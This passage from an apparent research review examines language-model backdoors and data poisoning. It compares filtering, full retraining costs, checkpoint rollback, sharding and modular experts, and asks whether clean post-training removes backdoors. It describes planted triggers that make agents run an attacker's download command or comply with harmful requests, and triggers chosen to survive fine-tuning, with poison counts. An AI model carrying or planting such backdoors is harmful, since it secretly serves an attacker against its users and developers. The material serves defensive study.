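Poisoned examples are therefore easiest to identify in a small fine-tuning set with obvious poison, where a developer may find nearly all of them with a word count, a language model or RepT. They are much harder to identify in the case of Phantom Transfer, where filters failed on a dataset that was entirely poisoned.

In pretraining data, the rarity of the poison is now an obstacle more than the amount of computation is. At Reddy and colleagues' speed, the 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues searched for facts would take about 16 days on the same eight processors, if the passages were of similar length. Souly and colleagues' largest model read 250 poisoned documents among roughly 155 million, or one in 620,000, assuming that the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones. The rate was one in 129 for Mack and colleagues and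 about one in 20 for Li and colleagues.

However, a developer with that much text can tolerate deleting a lot of it by mistake. The following table gives rough calculations, not experimental results, of how many of the 250 poisoned documents would remain. It assumes that the scores of clean and poisoned documents follow two bell curves of equal width, set as far apart as Reddy and colleagues' two AUC values imply.

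| Share of all documents deleted | Poison left, AUC 0.604 | Poison left, AUC 0.865 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 244 | 195 |
| 20% | 170 | 59 |
| 50% | 89 | 15 |

At the higher AUC, deleting the top-ranked fifth of the data would leave 59 poisoned documents, and Souly and colleagues' attack failed even with 100. Only about one in every 160,000 deleted documents would be poisoned. A search can therefore have almost no precision and still remove enough of the poison, as long as the developer is willing to retrain on the remaining data.

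No one knows whether any method would reach such an AUC on pretraining poison. Chang and colleagues searched a full pretraining set for facts rather than poison, and Reddy and colleagues used a million post-training examples with nothing planted in them. Mack and colleagues planted poison in pretraining text, but they searched fewer than 13,000 documents and their precision was low.

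## Retraining without the poison, and what it costs

A developer with a list of poisoned documents can delete them from the training set and train a new model from random starting weights. This is exact removal by definition, because the new model was trained without those documents. The developer doesn't need to know where the old model stored the backdoor or find a test that reveals it. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023), which compares ways of deleting data from models that answer database queries, counts only two of its methods as exact. One is full retraining, and the other retrains parts of a model that was divided up in advance.

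The guarantee covers only the documents on the list. If 90 others went unnoticed, the new model has trained on those 90 and may have learned from them.

### What a retraining run has to repeat

If the poison was in the pretraining data, the developer has to repeat post-training as well. Every post-training update was computed from weights that the poison had altered, so adding the old updates to the new pretrained weights would bring back some of the poison's influence. Subtracting a document's updates failed in the two-weight model for the same reason.

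Reinforcement learning adds a second problem because it trains a model by rewarding answers the model writes. The poisoned model wrote the old answers, so the new model has to write its own. Any synthetic training text that the poisoned model produced also has to be replaced, but the developer can reuse examples that people wrote.

If the poison was only in the fine-tuning data, the pretrained weights are clean and the developer can start again from there.

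### Counting the operations

A common rule gives the amount of arithmetic in a training run:

operations = 6 × weights × training tokens

For each token, running the model forwards takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working backwards to get the gradients takes about twice as much, which makes six operations in all. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, the rule gives

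6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into money in two steps:

chip-hours = operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Their figures are for Nvidia's H800 chip, which can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed a real run achieves, which they put at 15% to 35% for pretraining. They assume each chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. The table applies the formula to four models, using the midpoints of these ranges. The chip-hours assume 25% utilisation, and the middle cost multiplies those chip-hours by $2.25.

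| Model | Operations | Chip-hours | Middle cost | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues' smallest, 600 million weights | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 49 | $110 | $50–$240 |
| Souly and colleagues' largest, 13 billion weights | 2.0 × 10²² | 22,800 | $51,000 | $24,000–$114,000 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 40 million | $91 million | $43 million–$202 million |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 560 million | $1.3 billion | $0.6 billion–$2.8 billion |

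A thousand chips could retrain the 13-billion-weight model in about a day, for less than the price of many cars. The cost of retraining is a serious obstacle only for much larger models.

The estimates for large models are rough, and probably high. The research institute Epoch AI inferred the operation count for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the model's benchmark scores. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the training cost at "a few $10M's", which is at or below the bottom of the range in the table.

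### What a frontier model costs

Grok 4 is the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings. Poleg reports in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. That also suggests a cost at the bottom of the range for Grok 4. The database spreads the purchase price of the chips over their working life and adds energy, which can give a lower figure than the cost of renting them.

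Newer models may have taken considerably more computation to train. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At the prices above, a run five times the size of Grok 4's would cost between $3 billion and $14 billion, though newer chips should lower that cost.

Reinforcement learning raises the estimate because chips spend more time generating text and less time running at full speed. Denain and Wu put chip utilisation during reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in their main text, and lower in their appendix. If half of Grok 4's operations had been reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the middle estimate would rise from $1.3 billion to $2.2 billion.

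But retraining repeats only the last step of development. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs for released models. Most of the rest went to experiments and synthetic data. A developer who removes a few hundred documents already knows how to train the model and can skip most of the experiments. Based on the shares Denain and Wu calculate, two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent roughly $32 million and $27 million on final runs over about a year.

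A leading developer could therefore afford a retraining run, but the expense would be noticeable. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's total spending on computing at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Retraining a model the size of Grok 4 would cost between 6% and 28% of that quarterly total.

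The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H800. Retraining would also take about 33 days, even using the entire site at 25% utilisation. Those chips could not serve customers or train the next model in the meantime.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Developers save checkpoints during training, so they could return to the last one from before the poison and continue training on cleaned data. To resume properly, they need the training code and the optimizer states as well as the weights. The optimizer states are running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of each update. Souly and colleagues could restart Pythia partway through training because its developers had published all three.

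How much this saves depends on when the model read the first poisoned document. If *n* documents are scattered at random through training, they divide the run into *n* + 1 stretches of equal average length, so

expected position of the first = 1 / (*n* + 1)

If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the training data, the first appears on average 1/251, or about 0.4%, of the way through training. For the 13-billion-weight model, restarting from that point would save about $200 of the $51,000 cost of retraining. The chance that the first 1% of training contained no poisoned documents is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%.

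A developer who accepts less than exact removal could save more compute. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, and on average a model trains on the hundredth of 250 about 40% of the way through training. Resuming from a checkpoint at that point, without the poison, would save two-fifths of the compute needed to retrain from scratch and should produce a model that has trained on too little poison to learn the backdoor. Nobody appears to have tested this. The resumed model would still have trained on about 100 poisoned documents, so a cautious developer would choose an earlier checkpoint.

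Rollback avoids much more retraining when the poison entered late. If it came from a dataset added for the last tenth of pretraining, the developer needs to repeat only that tenth and post-training. If a contractor supplied it for fine-tuning, the developer can keep all of pretraining. These savings are possible only if the developer recorded when the model trained on each dataset and didn't mix the suspect source evenly into the rest of the data.

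### Training on separate shards

Instead of relying on luck with timing, a developer can divide up the training from the start so that each document affects only part of the model. The best-known design is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), from Bourtoule and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*. It works as follows:

1. The developer splits the dataset into shards that share no examples.
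2. They train a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange no updates.
3. Within a shard, they add the data in slices and save the weights before each new slice.
4. When someone uses the system, every model answers and a program combines the answers.

To delete a document, the developer finds its shard, restores that shard's model to the weights saved before the document's slice, and retrains it from there without the document. With 20 shards, removing one document means retraining at most a twentieth of the system. The result is exact because no other model was trained on the document.

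With 250 documents, the saving disappears. Each has a 19 in 20 chance of missing a given shard, so the chance that the shard escapes all of them is

(19/20)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0000027

or about 3 in a million. The developer would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models. Even ten poisoned documents would hit eight shards on average. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists this as a limitation of SISA: deletions that fall in several shards at once take a great deal of computation. For half the shards to escape 250 documents, the developer would need about 360 of them, each with only 720 million of the 260 billion tokens.

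However, sharding might have prevented the attack. The number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, and with 20 shards each model would train on only 12 or 13 of the 250. Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few. If the developer assigns documents to shards at random, the attacker can't concentrate the poison and would need somewhere between 2,000 and 5,000 documents to give every model 100 to 250. This is a prediction from their results, which they didn't test, and it would fail for a backdoor that a model can learn from a dozen examples.

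Twenty full-sized models, each trained on a twentieth of the text, take no more computation to train than one model, but about twenty times as much to run. Each would also be badly undertrained, with one token of text per weight instead of 20. Bourtoule and colleagues' method suits classifiers, because the models can vote on a label. A chatbot would need another way to combine answers, such as averaging the models' probabilities for the next token.

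According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), SISA keeps its accuracy on simple tasks but needs help on complex ones, for example from transfer learning, in which every model starts from weights already trained on other data. If that data includes the poisoned web text, every shard's model inherits the poison.

### Models with removable parts

Random shards spread one attacker's documents over the whole system. A developer who expects to distrust whole suppliers can instead give each data source its own part of the model. *FlexOlmo* (2025) does this with a mixture of experts. In this design, some layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token.

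The developers began with a public model of 7 billion weights. Each data owner took a copy and trained an expert on 50 billion tokens of their own data, without sharing that data. The combined model has eight experts and 37 billion weights, of which it uses 20 billion for each token. Since the owners train separately, someone can remove one expert without changing the others.

Average scores over eight benchmarks show how much the separation reduces performance in a smaller version with four experts, one each for general web text, mathematics, educational text and code.

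| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| *FlexOlmo* without extra router training | 46.7 |
| *FlexOlmo* | 47.8 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, same computation, half the data | 46.3 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, twice the computation, all the data | 51.5 |

With equal computation, the separable model did slightly better than the ordinary one, which was trained on only half the data. It scored 3.7 points lower than a model trained on all the data together, and on one benchmark the gap was 17.3 to 27.0. Some of that gap must come from the other model's extra computation, so these results don't isolate the effect of keeping the sources apart.

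Dropping an expert may not count as exact removal. The extra router training, on 5 billion tokens, happens after the experts are combined, so a strict developer would either repeat it without the suspect expert or skip it and accept the lower score. Either option requires far less training than the 400 billion tokens used for the experts.

The larger limitation is that the design can only remove whole sources, not individual documents. This works when a contractor or publisher turns out to be untrustworthy, provided that the developer knows which one and can do without its clean data too. It doesn't help when an attacker posts poisoned documents on the open web and they end up in the public text that trained the starting model. Every expert began as a copy of that model, so the developer can't drop it.

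### How good the filter has to be

None of these shortcuts works well against poison scattered through web text, so the developer is left with full retraining. Before paying for it, they need to know whether they have found enough of the poison. Exact removal requires all of it. Stopping the attack may require less, and if up to 100 documents are harmless, the share of *n* planted documents that a filter must catch is

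required share = 1 − 100 / *n*

| Documents planted | Must catch, if 100 are harmless | Must catch, if only 20 are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 92% |
| 500 | 80% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 98% |
| 2,500 | 96% | 99.2% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% | 99.92% |

A filter that misses two in five poisoned documents is good enough against 250 of them but useless against 2,500. An attacker would only have to post ten times as much text to reach 2,500, and those documents would still make up only 0.0016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training data. In the rough calculation for a gradient search with an AUC of 0.865, deleting the top-ranked half of the dataset left 15 of 250 poisoned documents. With 2,500, the same deletion would leave about 150, which may be enough for a backdoor.

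Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that share would be about 418,000 documents of the length they used, and a filter would have to catch 99.98% of them. An attack that large would be much easier to notice, though, and a developer who noticed it could throw out the whole source.

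The figure of 100 comes from one kind of backdoor, Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack. The true limit for that attack could be anywhere between 100 and 250, because they tested nothing in between. The limit could be far lower for other behaviours. Fu and Gao poisoned an adapter with 50 examples, but Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more poison. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't know which column of the table applies.

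The percentages also depend on a filter missing each document independently of the others. Two independent filters that each catch 80% would together catch 96%. But if an attacker writes 2,500 documents in the same style, a filter will probably catch nearly all of them or nearly none, and a second filter that looks for similar things will miss the same ones. Draganov and colleagues' filters, for instance, all missed almost the entire poisoned dataset.

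If the developer knows the trigger, a small trial run could show whether the filter removed enough poison before they pay for the full run. Models of every size needed about the same number of poisoned documents, so the trial could use a model with 600 million weights instead of 13 billion. The small model would have to be trained on the whole filtered dataset, because a sample would contain only some of the remaining poison. By the formula above, this would cost about $2,400, or 5% of the full run. If the trigger had no effect on the small model, that would be encouraging but not conclusive, because Souly and colleagues never trained a model that small on that much text.

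### Leaving the poison out of the next model

The cost of retraining probably matters less than the figures suggest, because developers replace their models anyway. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes measurements that OpenAI recently published for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, which is about one model every four months. A developer who finds poison in the current model can delete it from the next model's dataset at almost no extra cost, since they were going to pay for that run anyway. Until then, they can withdraw the poisoned model or go back to an older one.

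Retraining works only once someone has found the poison. Otherwise the next dataset will probably include the same web pages, and the next model will learn the same backdoor. Souly and colleagues point out that larger datasets also give attackers more places to plant documents.

A new release also doesn't always involve new pretraining, so customers can't tell from a version number whether the developer started over. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, although o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Equal losses don't prove that two models share pretrained weights, but a developer can improve a model a great deal without pretraining it again. The new release then starts from weights that still contain any poison from the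 original pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-5 as breaking with a pattern in which each new GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the last.

Replacement is also much easier for a company that keeps its weights private, because it can switch every user to the clean model at once. A developer that has released its weights can't recall or change other people's copies, which can stay in use for years. For example, Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and two groups, Yu and colleagues and Li and colleagues, still used it for their backdoor experiments in 2025.

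People have also fine-tuned many of these copies, compressed them to run on smaller machines, or merged them with other models, and each resulting model starts from the poisoned weights. Companies build on their own releases too. Denain and Wu think it likely that any large models OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai sold without releasing the weights began from the same pretrained weights as their public models, with a little further training. Releasing a clean version of the original does not fix these derivatives. Their owners would have to hear about the poison, download the new weights and repeat their own fine-tuning, and no developer has a complete list of the owners.

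## Whether later clean training and safety training remove a backdoor

If post-training or later fine-tuning removed backdoors as a side effect, a developer who found poison in the pretraining data could avoid retraining the model from scratch. The evidence conflicts. In an experiment from October 2026, a backdoor still worked after three stages of clean post-training, but in one from June 2026, a single clean stage cut a backdoor's success to almost zero.

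Clean training here means training on unpoisoned data by someone who isn't trying to remove a backdoor. It often includes preference training. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. An older method first trains a reward model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the language model's answers.

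### A backdoor that survived three clean stages

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through every stage of building a command-line agent. They pretrained Qwen3-design models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or roughly 500,000 short documents.

The poisoned data linked a trigger to a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's ordinary request. The other was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads, such as a web page or a support ticket.

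Post-training used only clean data. Fine-tuning came first, with five passes over about 144,000 examples, roughly 15,000 of which came from a safety dataset. Preference training then used 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks. The table gives averages over three runs. Every column except the last shows the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

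| Trigger | Weights | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single attempts, after all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
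| Rare string | 4 billion | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

In the largest model, the file-path trigger worked on 48.7% of single attempts after fine-tuning, 48.3% after preference training and 50.9% after reinforcement learning. It worked equally well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents, so blocking the exact paths found in those documents would have helped a developer very little.

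Models pretrained on clean data never issued the command. After post-training, the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger and matched the clean models on standard benchmarks.

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor easier to detect. Right after pretraining, the file-path trigger worked on an average of 30.2% of prompts in the largest model, with the three runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. Hu and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the test's chat format, which the models had not yet learned. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed a backdoor that worked almost every time in the finished agent.

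### What one success in 32 attempts means

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works gives a much higher figure than the usual attack success rate. Hu and colleagues chose it because an agent handles many requests and an attacker needs only one to work. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, the two measures would be related by

share of prompts with a success = 1 − (1 − *p*)³²

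In one run of the largest model with the rare string, 3.96% of single attempts succeeded. The formula then predicts at least one success on 73% of prompts, but the actual figure was 20.0%, so the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts. Someone testing for a backdoor like this would learn more from trying many different prompts than from repeating a few.

### Results with less poison

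Hu and colleagues also reduced the number of poisoned documents, using the rare string and the largest model. With 50,000 documents instead of 500,000, the trigger worked on 0.8% of prompts after all three stages. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the training tokens, it worked on 1.4% of prompts, which corresponds to 0.07% of single attempts. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance probably explains why the trigger worked slightly more often with fewer documents. The backdoor had not quite disappeared, because the same models never issued the command on those tasks without the trigger.

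With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five combinations of model size and trigger tested, although that number had been enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. Making an agent run a specific command evidently takes more poisoned documents, at least of this kind, than making a model produce gibberish.

Differences between runs make the weaker results hard to interpret. With the file-path trigger, three runs of the 1.7-billion-weight model ended between 24.4% and 83.5%. With the rare string, a single run of that size trained on 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8%, while runs with ten times as many averaged 4.0%. The run with fewer poisoned documents also had less clean text, 40 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

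### Backdoors that faded

Souly and colleagues had earlier seen backdoors weaken under clean training, in some cases almost to nothing. They planted a backdoor in Pythia that switched the model from English to German, using three mixtures of poisoned and clean batches, and each mixture gave an attack success rate of almost 100%. They then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the success rate fell slowly in all three cases. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so the early rate of decline did not reliably predict how much would remain.

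In a separate run, they inserted five batches of only poisoned data near the end of pretraining and finished the original schedule on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean training steps. The drop between steps 100 and 1,000 is then only about as large as the drop between steps 10 and 100, so removing the last of a backdoor could take a very long time. Meanwhile, the model quickly stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which made the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

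Fine-tuning on clean data had a larger effect. Mixing clean examples with the poison hardly weakened the attack on Llama 3.1 8B, but when Souly and colleagues trained the model on all the poison first and then on 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success rate fell close to zero. The order matters because a model trained on a mixture keeps encountering poison until the end. The later examples were harmless instructions and included no refusals, even though the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests.

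Souly and colleagues also built a small imitation of safety training for the German backdoor. It consisted of up to 2,000 questions in German with answers in English, so it directly opposed the planted behaviour. In Pythia, this training cut the backdoor's success rate to almost zero, with or without general instruction training beforehand. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, where they had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30%, but not to zero. Real safety data cover many behaviours and may contain very little that opposes a particular backdoor. They say that they did not test realistic post-training.

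### Does safety training deactivate a backdoor or remove it?

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a standard safety dataset instead of an imitation. They fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training then reduced compliance to nearly zero in all four models, whether it used DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model.

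Sanderson and colleagues conclude that this training deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it. Their main evidence comes from runs in which an attacker also poisoned the preference data. The table shows results for DPO on the smallest model.

| Refusals poisoned in fine-tuning | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
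| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Poisoning the fine-tuning data made the later attack somewhat easier, since poisoning the two stages at 0.5% and 1% worked better than poisoning 1.5% of the preference data alone. But none of these runs trained the backdoored model on clean data and then restored the backdoor. They show that poisoned preference training can preserve or strengthen an existing backdoor, but they provide little evidence about how much of it remains after clean preference training.

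Another experiment, which did include a clean stage in between, suggests the opposite. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data, ran clean DPO, and then ran reinforcement learning with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor stayed suppressed, whereas the same two kinds of poison had produced a strong attack in the larger models without the clean DPO stage. Clean DPO therefore made the backdoor harder to revive by this method. Some of the backdoor could still have remained, because reinforcement learning can only reward harmful compliance if the model occasionally complies. Fu and Gao's relearning test would be more sensitive because it trains the model directly on poisoned examples.

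The case for calling this deactivation is simpler for the reinforcement learning runs, because Sanderson and colleagues trained only an adapter at that stage and left the weights that contained the backdoor unchanged. The adapter counteracted those weights, so removing it would bring back the backdoor, along with everything else the model did before the reinforcement learning. This argument doesn't apply to DPO, which changed all the weights.

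### Four attacks through the same post-training

Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made models do what safety data train them not to do. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, compared different planted behaviours under the same clean training, which helps show whether that conflict matters. They used models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, with a separate set for each attack. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then post-trained it with fine-tuning and DPO on data about helpfulness and safety.

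| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produces gibberish | Yes | Worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeats its private instructions | Yes | Above 1 billion weights, leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complies with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Prefers a chosen product or false claim | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

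The gibberish attack was the most robust, and still had a clear effect when Zhang and colleagues cut the poison to 0.001% of the training tokens. They counted an attack as persistent if the poisoned models differed measurably from clean ones after post-training, so "persistent" in their paper doesn't always mean that the attack worked reliably.

The attack on safety failed by that standard. Safety training had stopped the harmful answers, but the trigger still often made the poisoned models write incoherently, which clean models did not do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack may also have failed because their models, which had only 5% of the usual pretraining for that design, were not capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer. A classifier for unsafe content would then detect few successes even if the backdoor had survived.

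### How the attacker planted the backdoor

An attacker who publishes a model can prepare it for the fine-tuning that users are likely to do. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, compared four ways of planting a backdoor that made small models refuse to answer. They attached the backdoor to the task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative. They then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews, followed by programming and mathematics with some clean reviews mixed in.

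| How the backdoor was planted | Llama 3.2 1B: at release | After reviews | After programming and maths | Qwen2.5 1.5B: at release | After reviews | After programming and maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, fixed rare trigger | 87% | 4% | 2% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned data, trigger chosen for easy learning | 100% | 77% | 29% | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Direct editing of weights | 49% | 53% | 55% | 53% | 54% | 52% |
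| Poisoned data, trigger chosen to last | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary poisoning mostly faded, and the version built to last did not fade at all. For that version, Cui and colleagues searched for a trigger whose poisoned examples push the model in much the same direction as the clean task does. The reasoning follows from a standard approximation for one small step of clean training:

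change in backdoor error ≈ −step size × (gradient of backdoor error · gradient of clean error)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, so each training step on clean data also reduces the backdoor's error. Cui and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.60 for the trigger chosen to last and 0.20 for an ordinary one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

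The formula can't be the whole explanation. A similarity of 0.20 is also positive, so clean training should have strengthened the ordinary backdoor slightly, yet its success rate fell from 100% to 70% in the smallest model. One possible reason is that the gradients were measured with respect to the last layer's output, while training follows gradients with respect to the weights.

When Cui and colleagues left the clean reviews out of the second round, the lasting backdoor in the Qwen model fell from 100% to 67%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 88% to 81%. Freezing part of the model also kept the backdoor at 100%, but the model then solved only 9.8% of the programming problems. Users who try to preserve what a model already does well may therefore preserve its backdoor too.

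This kind of attack requires the attacker to have the model and run a search on it, which someone who posts poisoned web pages can't do for a model that doesn't exist yet. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar method for software agents and also concludes that how an attacker trains a backdoor can affect whether it survives. It cites Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which found that backdoors planted by fine-tuning can remain active through safety training.

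A later replication on Llama models, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that whether clean training removed the backdoor depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. They tried two kinds of clean fine-tuning, one on helpful, honest and harmless answers and one that taught the model to talk like a pirate.

| Model | Backdoor training distilled from written reasoning | After helpful and harmless answers | After pirate answers |
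|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Still there | Still there |

In the larger model, changing only the training algorithm used to plant the backdoor let it survive training on the helpful and harmless answers. Training on pirate talk has nothing to do with safety, but it changes the style of every answer, which may disturb more of what the model learned. The last backdoor survived even when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights with learning rates too high for practical use. They had planted it with 37 million tokens of text, compared with more than 100 million for the others, so extra poisoned training doesn't explain its durability.

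### Clean reinforcement learning on other tasks

Coding agents usually get reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks, with no reward model for safety. Syros and colleagues tested this kind of training on agents with 4 billion and 9 billion weights after planting a backdoor by fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had made the agents worse at ordinary programming tasks. Brief clean reinforcement learning restored most or all of that ability but left the attack success rate almost unchanged. In this case, clean training helped the attacker by repairing damage that might have made a user suspicious.

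The backdoor may have survived because a reward for completing a task does not penalise extra actions that leave the result intact. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) argues that harmless reinforcement learning can even strengthen a dormant backdoor.

In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), preference training on an unrelated subject weakened the attack without removing it. The researchers poisoned the reasoning examples used to train a 3-billion-weight model, then ran clean DPO on 10,000 examples of correct and incorrect mathematics. Attack success fell but stayed above 50%, and the model's benchmark scores also fell. The researchers think the new reasoning style conflicted with the old one and weakened everything the model had learned from the earlier examples, both the attack and the useful skills.

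### Why the results disagree

These experiments differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate why a backdoor survived in one team's experiment and disappeared in another's. Researchers have tested some of the likely explanations directly, but for others, the only evidence comes from such comparisons.

Backdoors planted during pretraining might be more durable because everything the model learns later builds on them. Two results fit this explanation: Hu and colleagues' backdoor, planted during pretraining, survived, while Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor, planted later, did not. Two others don't fit. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Pythia by resuming its pretraining, then almost eliminated it, and Syros and colleagues' backdoor survived even though it came from fine-tuning. None of these teams planted the same backdoor at both stages and then applied the same clean training.

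*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers indirect evidence that a backdoor learned in pretraining can survive later training. Models whose pretraining data included favourable text about AI remained better aligned than others after identical fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference training on 270,000 pairs. However, the effect was a general tendency with no trigger, and the comparison doesn't show whether it would have faded sooner if the same text had been used in fine-tuning instead.

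Whether later training removes a backdoor may depend on whether the clean data oppose the planted behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation well, since the only attack that failed was the one that safety data contradict. The explanation also fits the results of Hu and colleagues and Sanderson and colleagues, who drew their preference pairs from the same public safety dataset. The pairs nearly eliminated a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests but had almost no effect on one that made it run a command during a routine task.

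That comparison is imperfect because Hu and colleagues' preference training was much gentler, with only about 220 updates and a learning rate one-fifth of Sanderson and colleagues'. Opposing data are also not always necessary. Training on harmless instructions weakened Souly and colleagues' backdoor in Llama, and training on pirate talk removed several backdoors that training on helpful and harmless answers had not. Since clean data rarely contain the trigger, both must have worked by changing weights that the model uses for both the backdoor and ordinary prompts. A direct test would be to repeat Zhang and colleagues' post-training without the safety examples and see whether the attack on safety survives, but they did not run it.

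Hu and colleagues directly compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some stated in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command. Others were imitation conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts after all three stages when the poison was statements, and on 3.2% when it was conversations. For the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

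They suggest that a model can apply a stated rule in a new format, while clean conversations easily overwrite a pattern of response. The results support the first claim better than the second. After fine-tuning, the backdoor planted with imitation conversations worked on only 3.3% of prompts, and the later stages barely changed that. The backdoor was therefore weak before preference training began, and the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning overwrote it or the model never learned it well. Zhang and colleagues also used imitation conversations, and their gibberish attack survived. Which format works better may depend on how complicated the planted behaviour is.

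**Model size.** In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the success rate of the file-path trigger rose steeply with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Most of that difference was already present after fine-tuning, when the rates were 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0%. Over the next two stages, the rates for the two smaller models fell by about 7% or 8% in relative terms, while the largest model's did not fall. Larger models therefore acquired a much stronger backdoor, but there is only weak evidence that they retained it better.

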